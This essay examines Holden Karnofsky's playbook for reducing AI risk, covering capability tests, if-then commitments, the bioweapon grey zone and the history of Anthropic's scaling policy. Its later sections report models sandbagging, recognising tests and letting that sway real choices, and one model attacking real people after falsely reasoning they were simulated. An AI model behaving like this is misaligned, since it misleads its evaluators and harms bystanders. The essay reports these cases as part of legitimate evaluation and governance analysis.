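# Safety standards and monitoring in Holden Karnofsky's playbook for reducing AI risk

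## The four-part playbook and what standards add to it

Companies train modern AI systems largely by trial and error. A system attempts a task, people or other software score the attempt, and training adjusts the system to do more of whatever scored well. Developers don't write the system's aims in code, so it can end up with aims they did not intend, in which case it is called misaligned. Some researchers think misaligned systems could take control of the world from humans once they are numerous enough and about as capable as people, though this is much debated.

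*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which Holden Karnofsky published in June 2023, recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, which seeks ways to build systems that do what their developers intend; standards and monitoring; successful but careful AI companies; and information security. By standards and monitoring, Karnofsky means tests of whether an AI system is dangerous, combined with a voluntary or legal rule against building or releasing those that are.

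Karnofsky is a funder by trade and says he is not an AI expert. He cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later the foundation Open Philanthropy, and took leave from the foundation in March 2023 to work on AI safety (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He credits much of the substance of his views to two researchers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of the AI company Anthropic, and the playbook post discloses the marriage and her significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. An 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, includes a segment on whether anyone can trust Anthropic, or any AI company. These ties matter because his argument often depends on what companies will do voluntarily.

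### Two problems, and why he speaks of a playbook

Karnofsky's picture of success starts from two problems. The first, which he calls the initial alignment problem, is to build the first AI systems with roughly human-level abilities and make them safe. He thinks this could be trivial or extremely hard. *Success without dignity*, an essay from earlier in 2023, explains how luck might be enough. A system trained on enormous amounts of human writing probably has some concept of "what my supervisor is hoping for", and a modest amount of further training could tie its behaviour to that concept. Much depends on accurate scoring. If a developer tells a system to make money and gives it a good score when it has secretly broken the law or faked the bank balance, the training rewards fraud. In 2023 Karnofsky was reassured that the best models had received little of this outcome-scored training, but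 he guessed that the situation would get worse. It did, and the leading companies have relied heavily on such training since late 2024.

Next is the deployment problem. Even if one company knows how to make a powerful system safely, others can build a dangerous one, and doing so gets cheaper every year. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield, where careful developers have to go slowly enough not to set anything off but fast enough that careless ones don't end up with the more powerful systems. He hopes the careful developers will team up until they outnumber the rest and can slow or stop them. Safe human-level systems would help a great deal, because a company could run huge numbers of them and do in a few months what would have taken human researchers thousands of years. He told Wiblin there was "a lot to hate about this idea", since it leaves the hard work to the most chaotic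 moment, but he still thinks it could work.

Karnofsky says these four plays are not a plan. He thinks people need a plan when doing nothing guarantees failure, as it does for someone who wants to start a company, but he does not think AI is like that. In *Success without dignity* he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent even if the community working on the problem stops growing and has no more surprising insights. If that is right, success does not require getting a whole series of difficult things right, so it makes sense to try several plays and do more of what works. He chose his four so that each play helps more the better it goes, and even partial success is useful if people neglect the others.

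### The four interventions

In alignment research, a small win would be a way to make the scoring more accurate, such as having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, or splitting a task into pieces that a person can check. Another would be staging fake opportunities to seize power that a system cannot tell from real ones. The big win would be a technique that any company can afford and that keeps working on systems far beyond human ability. Karnofsky thinks this is unlikely to arrive soon. His main worry is that AI will pass human level so quickly that nobody will have put human-level systems to work on safety, leaving developers to face the harder problem without their help. He accepts that the move from human level to far beyond it could take only months.

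For standards, a small win would be several leading companies announcing that they will follow a rough, voluntary standard, with plenty of room for cheating and no penalty for leaving except having to say so publicly. Karnofsky thinks even this would make companies more careful. At the other extreme, governments would turn the working practice into law, and one or more of them would enforce it abroad, by sanctions or cyberattack if necessary, until building a dangerous system was difficult and risky anywhere. He largely shares the worry that companies will game any standard, but he takes more seriously the possibility that standards will slow down only the companies conscientious enough to obey them.

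A careful AI company that keeps up with its competitors could fund safety research from its profits, develop good practices for others to copy, and give people who care about the risk some experience and standing. Karnofsky thinks it could do this without speeding up the race much, provided it releases nothing more advanced than its rivals already have. The biggest benefit would come if the company gained a lead of several months and spent it on automated safety research and on finding out how dangerous the new systems are. But an AI company can also do practically unlimited harm, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will slow down when the danger requires it. Until the systems are catastrophic, there is always a case for moving fast now to stay relevant and do good later. Karnofsky calls running such a company the trickiest of the four parts of his playbook, and the one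 with the most potential for damage.

Information security is mostly about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that a handful of excellent security people could make theft by a foreign state difficult and unreliable, and that a thief delayed by some months might end up with an outdated system. He sees no big win, apart from a far-fetched scenario in which someone builds a computing environment secure enough to hold a misaligned system more capable than people. Some sceptics think protection is hopeless, while others think companies will simply hire the necessary professionals. Hiring may be harder than the second group expects. A security specialist laughed at Karnofsky when he asked for help spotting candidates for a security job at Open Philanthropy.

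### What standards do for the other three

Most of what Karnofsky wants takes money and time that competitors can spend on something else. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on his blog Cold Takes in January 2023, he traces much of the danger to every company feeling it must stay ahead, so that none will slow down alone. He compares safety standards to the Clean Air Act. Nobody expects a carmaker to voluntarily delay a new model to clean up its exhaust, but once the law requires cleaner exhaust from all carmakers, reducing pollution becomes part of making a profit. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on the blog the following month, describes the aim as changing incentives so that AI projects have to make progress on alignment and security to earn money.

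Karnofsky's second analogy to Wiblin compared AI companies to drug companies. Much of a large drug company's expertise is in running trials and documenting that its products are safe and effective, because it cannot sell them otherwise. If AI companies faced a similar test, their managers would have to ask how well alignment research was going, whereas today they can point to the size of the safety team. An outsider who found a good alignment method could also sell it to these companies.

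The best argument for including standards among the four is that they can put commercial pressure behind safety, but Karnofsky himself says this works only if the tests catch real danger. His January 2023 essay describes a scenario in which companies train their systems against every bad incident they notice. Recorded incidents fall almost to zero, but the systems have also learned to avoid getting caught. A standard based on that incident count would reward companies for producing systems whose misalignment is well hidden.

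Standards need the other interventions too. Companies and governments will accept an expensive rule more readily if someone shows them the danger, and that demonstration would probably come from alignment research. Karnofsky describes a system that misbehaves, improves as its developers train the misbehaviour out, and eventually seems impeccable. Researchers then examine its internal workings and find that it checks every situation for a chance to misbehave unseen. One well-documented case like this could make a big difference. A careful company can try out tests and precautions on the largest models, and other companies can copy a practice that already works much more easily than they can invent their own. Security matters because a company may keep a dangerous model off the market, but a thief who steals the weights can run the model and train away any safe behaviour it had. Karnofsky therefore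 wanted standards to include security requirements.

### Why he thought standards necessary, and neglected

Karnofsky went further when he told Wiblin that any success story eventually has to include standards and monitoring. He reached this view by writing specific, admittedly invented accounts of how the arrival of powerful AI might go well, and looking for what they had in common. Nearly all of them needed a way to stop dangerous systems, because building safe systems does not get rid of dangerous ones. The most promising way he had heard of was to test systems and act on the results.

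*Success without dignity* is less strict. It lists several ways the deployment problem might turn out well. In one, a cheap, dependable alignment method spreads everywhere. In another, AI becomes so good at repairing security holes that people can contain even very capable systems. Neither depends on standards being in place first. Karnofsky does expect that people with plenty of safe AI would then use their advantage to set up standards and contain the dangerous systems, so the two positions are consistent if "eventually" can mean after safe AI is widespread. But on that reading, the argument shows only that the world will need some such regime at some point, not that companies should have begun in 2023 with crude tests and voluntary promises. For starting then, he argues more modestly that the regime might arrive very late, with powerful AI systems designing it, and that it seems better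 to start earlier.

Karnofsky also thought hardly anyone was working on standards. In the playbook post, he wrote that standards and security got little emphasis from people trying to prevent human extinction, and in the interview he called standards the "most nascent" of the playbook's four parts. He spent part of his leave studying how safety standards work in older industries and advising ARC Evals, a group that was designing tests for dangerous AI abilities. He did not want governments to get involved quickly. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (February 2023), he called them "stickier" than companies, meaning slower to drop rules that have stopped making sense, and feared they would treat AI mainly as a contest with other countries.

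That left companies to go first. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, published a few days before the essay on governments, Karnofsky suggested that they write down which abilities would make a system dangerous and what they would do if they found such a system. He thought these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody could foresee the circumstances well enough to write binding ones. The general shortage of openings had eased by January 2024, when Karnofsky reported in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that established organisations had a good number of promising jobs. About two years earlier, he had struggled to name concrete opportunities.

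### Whether partial measures help

All of this assumes that an imperfect standard or a partly secure company is worth having, which many people who worry about AI deny. The title *Success without dignity* is a response to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, who thought humanity's prospects were so poor that it might as well aim to die with dignity. In his view, success requires something close to a miracle, and modest improvements do nothing.

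The value of a safety measure depends on how likely survival was without it. If a measure doubles the odds of survival, a 50 percent chance rises to 67 percent, but a one-in-a-thousand chance rises only to about two in a thousand. In the second case, people would be better off looking for a long shot that might change everything. Karnofsky thinks the world is somewhere in the middle of that range, where extra effort counts most and reckless long shots are a bad idea. He compares safety measures to a bednet that has holes but may still keep the person under it from getting malaria.

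Karnofsky's case for being in the middle rests partly on the burden of proof: an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone certain of it needs an argument. He has heard three main ones. AI might advance so fast that it surpasses its supervisors before any safe human-level systems exist to help them. It might be very hard to reach human-level ability without producing a system that has dangerous ambitions. And attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He considers each plausible but less than 50 percent likely. If each had a 40 percent chance and they were independent, at least one would be true 78 percent of the time. They are surely not independent, and his approach needs only a modest chance of success to make sense, so this calculation does not refute him, but it does leave room for much more pessimism than his tone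 suggests.

Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that if there is a 50% chance Yudkowsky is right, people should act as though he is wrong, because only then do their actions matter. Karnofsky found this slightly suspicious and agreed with Yudkowsky that people should live in the world they think they are in, but he puts the chance that doom is nearly certain well below 50%. He also suspects that some pessimists like their conclusion because it excuses them from dealing with public relations and regulators and lets them concentrate on brilliant ideas, though even if some do, that has no bearing on whether they are right.

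Shulman makes a narrower objection, which Karnofsky quotes in the playbook post and calls reasonable. Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut the use of both by more than half, and the countries that carried on did not come to dominate the world economy. But AI grows much faster. Shulman estimates that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who ignores the rules and has a sixteenth of everyone else's resources reaches today's danger level in two years, or sooner if growth speeds up. Cutting that developer's resources by another factor of four adds only one more year. Shulman still thinks the delay is worthwhile, because an extra three, six or twelve months might be enough to get alignment to work. But on this argument, a standard that does not bind everyone only delays the danger,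 and alignment research has to succeed during the delay.

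## How a standard would detect danger and what it would require

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* gives one example of a standard, which Karnofsky admits is oversimplified. The standard depends on whether an AI system could replicate "in the wild", meaning copy itself onto other computers and cover its own costs without human help. Suppose a company has just trained a model and wants to know whether this standard allows its release.

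### One model, step by step

Testers give the model access to its own weights and tell it to spread. It has to find a way to make money, open an account with a server rental company, install a copy of itself on a rented server, and have that copy earn more. Karnofsky stressed to Wiblin that none of this requires breaking into anything. The model could run ordinary phishing scams or do small paid jobs online, as long as it takes basic precautions to hide that it is an AI. The test measures whether the model can replicate when a person tells it to, even if it would never do so unprompted, since a terrorist group might well give it that instruction.

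In a footnote, Karnofsky sets the threshold at thousands of copies of a model that have tens of millions of dollars and could survive an attempt by a few private companies to shut them down. ARC Evals, which he was advising, began with an easier test in which hardly anyone tries to stop the model. It concluded that, as far as it could tell, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not pass even this test.

Karnofsky would let an outside auditor decide whether the model passes, or accept a company test that an auditor has tried to find fault with. He would also accept the company's own test with no auditor, reasoning that employees would expose a false result. This safeguard is weak because it works only if an employee knows the result is false and is willing to say so.

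If the model seems able to replicate, the company may not release it or train a significantly larger one until it has given strong assurances about security and alignment. For security, reputable outsiders try to break into the company's systems. For alignment, the company publishes its reasons for believing that the model does what its developers intend. It has to address the main reasons this might be hard to tell and take public comments, perhaps with an outside review as well. The security condition is much firmer, because a company can plainly fail a break-in test, while an argument for alignment is only more or less convincing. Karnofsky doesn't say who could reject a bad argument.

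### Capability, alignment and meta-capability

The replication test is a capability evaluation, which measures whether a system could do something dangerous, whether or not it is inclined to. Alignment evaluations measure whether a system does what its designers want. Karnofsky puts jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, under alignment because the model gives the user something its designers tried hard to prevent.

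For anyone worried about misalignment, one advantage of testing capabilities first is that a company must stop if its model could do serious harm with bad aims, even if nobody has proved that the model has them. The company then has to make the case that the model doesn't have such aims.

Karnofsky also describes meta-capabilities, which are abilities that make it hard to be confident about a model's other abilities. One is replication, since a company may find that its model can't design a bioweapon and still have no idea what 10,000 copies could do together. Another is the ability to guide a person through building a new, powerful model without the original's restrictions. A third is sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately performs below its ability. Karnofsky worries most about a model that has both a directly dangerous ability and a meta-capability,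 because its developers can no longer measure the danger.

### Tripwires and buffers

Karnofsky set out the general form of such rules, the if-then commitment, in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. A company promises that if a model has capability X (the tripwire), precautions Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or development if they aren't. People who think the danger is close and people who think it will never come can agree on such a promise, since the second group expects it to require little beyond running the tests.

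His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on weapons. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A company whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A company that can't do both should not keep the model.

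The ideal test, which nobody can run, would be to recruit people like this, give the model to some of them and only ordinary resources to the rest, and see how many build and release a weapon. Researchers can approximate it fairly closely in a laboratory with a harmless pathogen that presents similar difficulties, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service. This shows where novices get stuck, and researchers can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests, but it doesn't measure any actual model. Asking the model questions about chemistry and biology is the cheapest option, and was the most common one when Karnofsky was writing.

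Answering a set of questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a useful adviser to someone trying to make one. But a model that does well may or may not be useful, and this limitation turned out to matter a great deal.

Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the company takes precautions once tests suggest a model is getting near the tripwire. This is sensible when tests are inexact and models improve quickly, but a company will sometimes pay for precautions before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

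### Why test results are hard to trust

A model that fails a test may pass it with a different prompt, a new tool or some extra training. When ARC Evals concluded that GPT-4 could not replicate itself, it had not yet tried fine-tuning, which is inexpensive further training on particular tasks. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky proposes giving skilled researchers enough time and resources to get the best performance they can out of a model. Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, if it has memorised the answers to similar problems.

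Karnofsky told Wiblin that outside auditing was quite hard because a company's own staff have the most practice at getting the best out of its model. They also have several versions of the model and many features that are hard to share all at once. Access has improved since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. ARC Evals has become an independent nonprofit named METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it.

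Reviewers with this kind of access sometimes disagree with the company. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Such reviews do scrutinize the company's argument, but the company wrote that argument and based it mostly on evidence it had gathered itself. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, similarly cautions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

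A standard would also have to specify when to test a model again. Karnofsky's example forbids a significantly larger model, but he could not say how much larger. Developers can also improve a model without making it larger, by improving its algorithms, giving it better tools, letting it take in more text at once, or finding better instructions for it. A limit on size would miss these improvements, and running a full set of tests after every change would be impractical.

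Because of these difficulties, Karnofsky had concluded by mid-2023 that the field was not ready for a detailed common standard like those that animal welfare campaigners ask food companies to adopt. He thought it might be better to start by asking each company to write down which tests it would run and when, and how it would know a model had become too dangerous to keep scaling up.

The Carnegie Endowment paper describes how the policies that companies published from late 2023 differ. OpenAI's policy rated models from "low" to "critical" and barred the release of any model still rated above "medium" after precautions. Google DeepMind's policy listed dangerous levels of ability but let the company choose the precautions for each level case by case.

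Because companies could write their own rules, work could begin before the science was settled. But the company also chooses both the danger threshold and the test for it, and can change either. Anthropic reworded its thresholds in 2026, and the one for novel biological weapons now covers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that the threshold leaves out other scenarios. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to modify a threshold if its model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way.

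### The grey zone

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, the level in its policy that requires stronger protections against misuse and theft of weights. Anthropic described this as precautionary. Its models had improved so much on its tests that it could no longer confidently rule out that the most advanced one would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Its tests that year included a small planning trial, which Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The trial measured only planning, and someone with a good plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon.

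Up to this point the buffer worked as Karnofsky intended, but the company then struggled to find out whether the danger was real. Anthropic (2026), announcing a revised policy that February, reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can't make a strong argument from their abilities that the risk is low. But passing these tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky calls it a grey zone. The company was still in it nine months after the switch to ASL-3, even though it had supported an extensive laboratory trial.

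Anthropic does not name the trial, but it is probably the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, was one of the trial's funders. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

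Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did a little better on individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

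This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. Neither group reached Karnofsky's illustrative 10 percent, even though the researchers had made the work easier by supplying the materials and splitting it into separate tasks. But each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, far less than six months of work. The researchers had also planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

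Results also depend on what one measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Answering questions is much closer to what language models are good at than keeping cells alive in a dish. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its paper came out the following February, when more powerful models were already available. Anthropic gives this delay as one of the main reasons such studies have not settled the matter.

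In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". This is consistent with the grey zone because the rating takes the protections into account. Evidence that people are trying to get such help has since become stronger. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, from September 2026, quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the company's findings and saw "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. But we can't tell from attempts alone how much the models would have helped.

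The grey zone is a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument because a tripwire was meant both to show a company when to take precautions and to produce evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to do the same. The ASL-3 case suggests that a company can take precautions on suspicion alone, at least when they are not too burdensome. Persuading others takes much better evidence, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty makes for a weak case.

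### Models that suspect a test

In 2023, Wiblin raised a more basic objection with Karnofsky: a cunning model that intended to turn on its developers would see through their tests, so testing might just select for models that are good at passing. Karnofsky replied that models would probably become dangerous in other ways before they could reliably underperform on purpose. Testers would see the danger first, and developers would then have to show that their models weren't hiding anything. He also suggested testing a series of gradually larger models, since a sudden bend in the scores might show where they began to fake their results, and giving a model a real chance to take over a sealed virtual environment, in the hope that it would reveal itself.

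According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models now often suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in testing weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own analysis of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 percent of them that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These findings don't refute Karnofsky's reply, since suspecting a test is much easier than convincingly failing one, but they make alignment tests harder to rely on.

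It also gives developers an excuse for bad results, because they can say that the model thought nobody real was involved. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

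## How voluntary commitments were meant to change companies, and what they changed

Karnofsky expected that companies could cheat on the first standard. In his 2023 example, a company can pick a lenient auditor or bend the rule against training a much larger model. He still thought such a standard would change how companies behave, because a company that releases a model it can't show to be safe risks bad press and unhappy employees, and a government might later enforce the rule it ignored. None of these risks is large, but together they make it somewhat more attractive to get the most out of a less capable model and put more effort into alignment. They also give people a financial incentive to find a convincing way to show that a model is safe.

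On this argument, a standard can change companies even if it doesn't last, as long as people notice and care when a company falls short. In the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky imagined the leading companies testing their models for a few years, failing to persuade anyone else, and giving up. He wasn't excited about that outcome, but he thought those companies would have had meaningfully different priorities in the meantime.

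### Drug trials and cage-free eggs

Karnofsky compared AI companies to drug companies, which must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI had no such framework, and he wanted a middle ground rather than the same degree of caution. He believes that things moved far too slowly during COVID and that governments overdo safety in many parts of the economy. The comparison explains how a test can redirect a company's efforts, but it is better evidence for regulation than for pledges, because the FDA can refuse a drug, while a company that fails a voluntary test can still release its model.

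His other comparison is with food companies' pledges on animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, many campaigners were handing out vegan leaflets or protesting with fake blood, and probably hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. The foundation hired Lewis Bollard, who favoured asking grocers and fast-food chains directly to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies often gave in after a handful of protesters turned up, and each pledge made it harder for the next company to refuse. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this had been the foundation's most successful programme.

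He also estimated that companies had kept "like 50%, maybe more" of the pledges, with campaigners returning to protest against those that hadn't. This is a rough figure given in conversation. Even if it is right, the same rate of compliance would achieve much less for AI safety than for hens. A company that keeps its egg pledge helps its hens whatever its competitors do, but someone who wants an AI system's help with a weapon can go to the company with the weakest protections.

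Cage-free eggs are also cheap, and Karnofsky says the campaigns worked only because their demands were cheap. Halting development is about the most expensive demand anyone could make of an AI company. The egg campaigns are therefore a decent reason to ask AI companies for inexpensive precautions, but they give little reason to expect a company to keep a promise to stop development.

### Careless competitors

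In 2023, Wiblin raised the main objection with Karnofsky, that a standard might just let the least worried company get ahead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all saying they worried about catastrophe, but Meta had a different attitude. Karnofsky considered this a serious risk. He hoped that once several companies had signed, the hold-outs would look reckless and have trouble attracting customers and talented staff, which would slow them down or push them to adopt standards of their own, perhaps weaker ones.

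He also suggested adding an exception to the standard, now usually called an escape clause. A company could release a potentially dangerous model if it showed either that the model was safe or that someone else was about to release a similar one. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company could then lead all the others into releasing dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that he found it hard to see how the standard would do any harm if careful companies had to wait until a competitor had actually caught up, but that it might speed up the race a little if they could act as soon as a competitor got close.

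The wording of these exceptions matters. METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which Karnofsky helped to develop, would let a company continue only after it had exhausted other ways of stopping its competitors, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and had told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggests a looser clause, which frees a company from its commitments once a competitor outside the agreement is close to building a more capable model. In a tight race some competitor is nearly always that close, so the company could use this exception almost all the time.

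By 2025, Karnofsky was less optimistic about how slowing down would affect a company's recruiting. He told 80,000 Hours that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to work on safety, which gives the company some room to take precautions. But if Anthropic slowed down, he expected its competitors to be delighted and to find recruiting easier, because they would attract people who want to be at the frontier and win.

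Karnofsky also denies that the race is a coordination problem, in which every company would rather go slowly and hurries only because the others do. He thinks too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown. He concedes that if the leading companies all had RSPs, and each was going ahead only because the others might, they should be able to solve the problem, but one or two companies that don't care are enough to change that.

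A careful company should make precautions cheap enough that even unconcerned competitors will adopt them. Karnofsky compares this to solar power, which needed a lot of subsidised research before it could compete on its own merits. This strategy makes sense for filters and monitoring, but it doesn't help with precautions that stay expensive.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It set out levels of protection, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and committed the company to pause if its models' abilities got ahead of its protections. Karnofsky says he had three goals for such policies. He wanted a forcing function, meaning a public goal that makes a company work harder on safety because missing it would be embarrassing. He also wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build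 agreement about how dangerous AI systems were becoming. He later joined Anthropic to work mainly on the RSP, so he knows a lot about how it worked in practice but is hardly impartial.

Karnofsky's best example of success, in an account he published in February 2026, is resistance to jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers built filters called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the RSP created pressure to do so. Engineers then had to make the filters run smoothly and cheaply in the live product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that offer Claude had to run the same filters. This took help from busy people across the company, some of whom had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes it would not have happened without something very like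 the RSP, although he is unsure that it was worth the effort. Nobody can check what Anthropic would have done otherwise, but it is plausible that a declared company goal makes staff more willing to help each other.

The policy worked less well for security. Anthropic's security team said that it couldn't meet the policy without more staff, and it got them. Anthropic also limited how much data can leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. But Karnofsky worries that this work displaced duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack.

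Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3, the protection level Anthropic activated in May 2025, required. Some thought that even a sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without the new data limits. That same month, Anthropic changed the standard to fit what it could do. It amended a footnote so that the standard did not require protection against any sophisticated insiders, where the earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state.

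The next levels were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by states, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. The goal was so unrealistic that it no longer motivated anyone. It also created what he calls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

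People have good reason to be suspicious when a company makes a close call in its own favour, as Anthropic did on February 10, 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If it had decided otherwise, its policy would have required it to make a full case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. The company admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold. Its judgement may well have been correct, and the decision did not save it much work, because it had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

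### Version 3.0

Karnofsky led the February 24, 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which removed the implied promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, recommends a stronger standard for all developers than Anthropic commits to meeting itself. Anthropic thinks that once AI can replace a company's research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, every developer should make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. The argument has to cover users backed by leading states and malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive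 logs of critical development work with AI systems checking them, and several kinds of testing. It says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced, but it promises to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3.

Two new kinds of document are supposed to keep pressure on Anthropic. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that are meant to be hard but achievable. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are, including some used only internally, and explain why the company is going ahead with them. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest now that an unwelcome finding no longer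 triggers a pause.

The Roadmap has produced at least one early result. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027, but according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. This is consistent with Karnofsky's claim that achievable goals work better, although Anthropic chose the goal and assessed the result itself.

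Two researchers writing for GovAI disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than admitting in a report that the risk is high. They also wanted more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's safety goals. This criticism is strong because a company can keep a modest promise whatever its competitors do.

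Anthropic and Karnofsky also explain the change differently. In its policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, while Karnofsky denies that this describes the race well. The difference matters for a set of Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Such promises could help if competitors also want to slow down. If Karnofsky is right about the competitors, the promises will rarely matter, and he expects them to do little good or harm.

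### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. They had said he should absolutely hold Anthropic to it. Another critic on the forum wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause.

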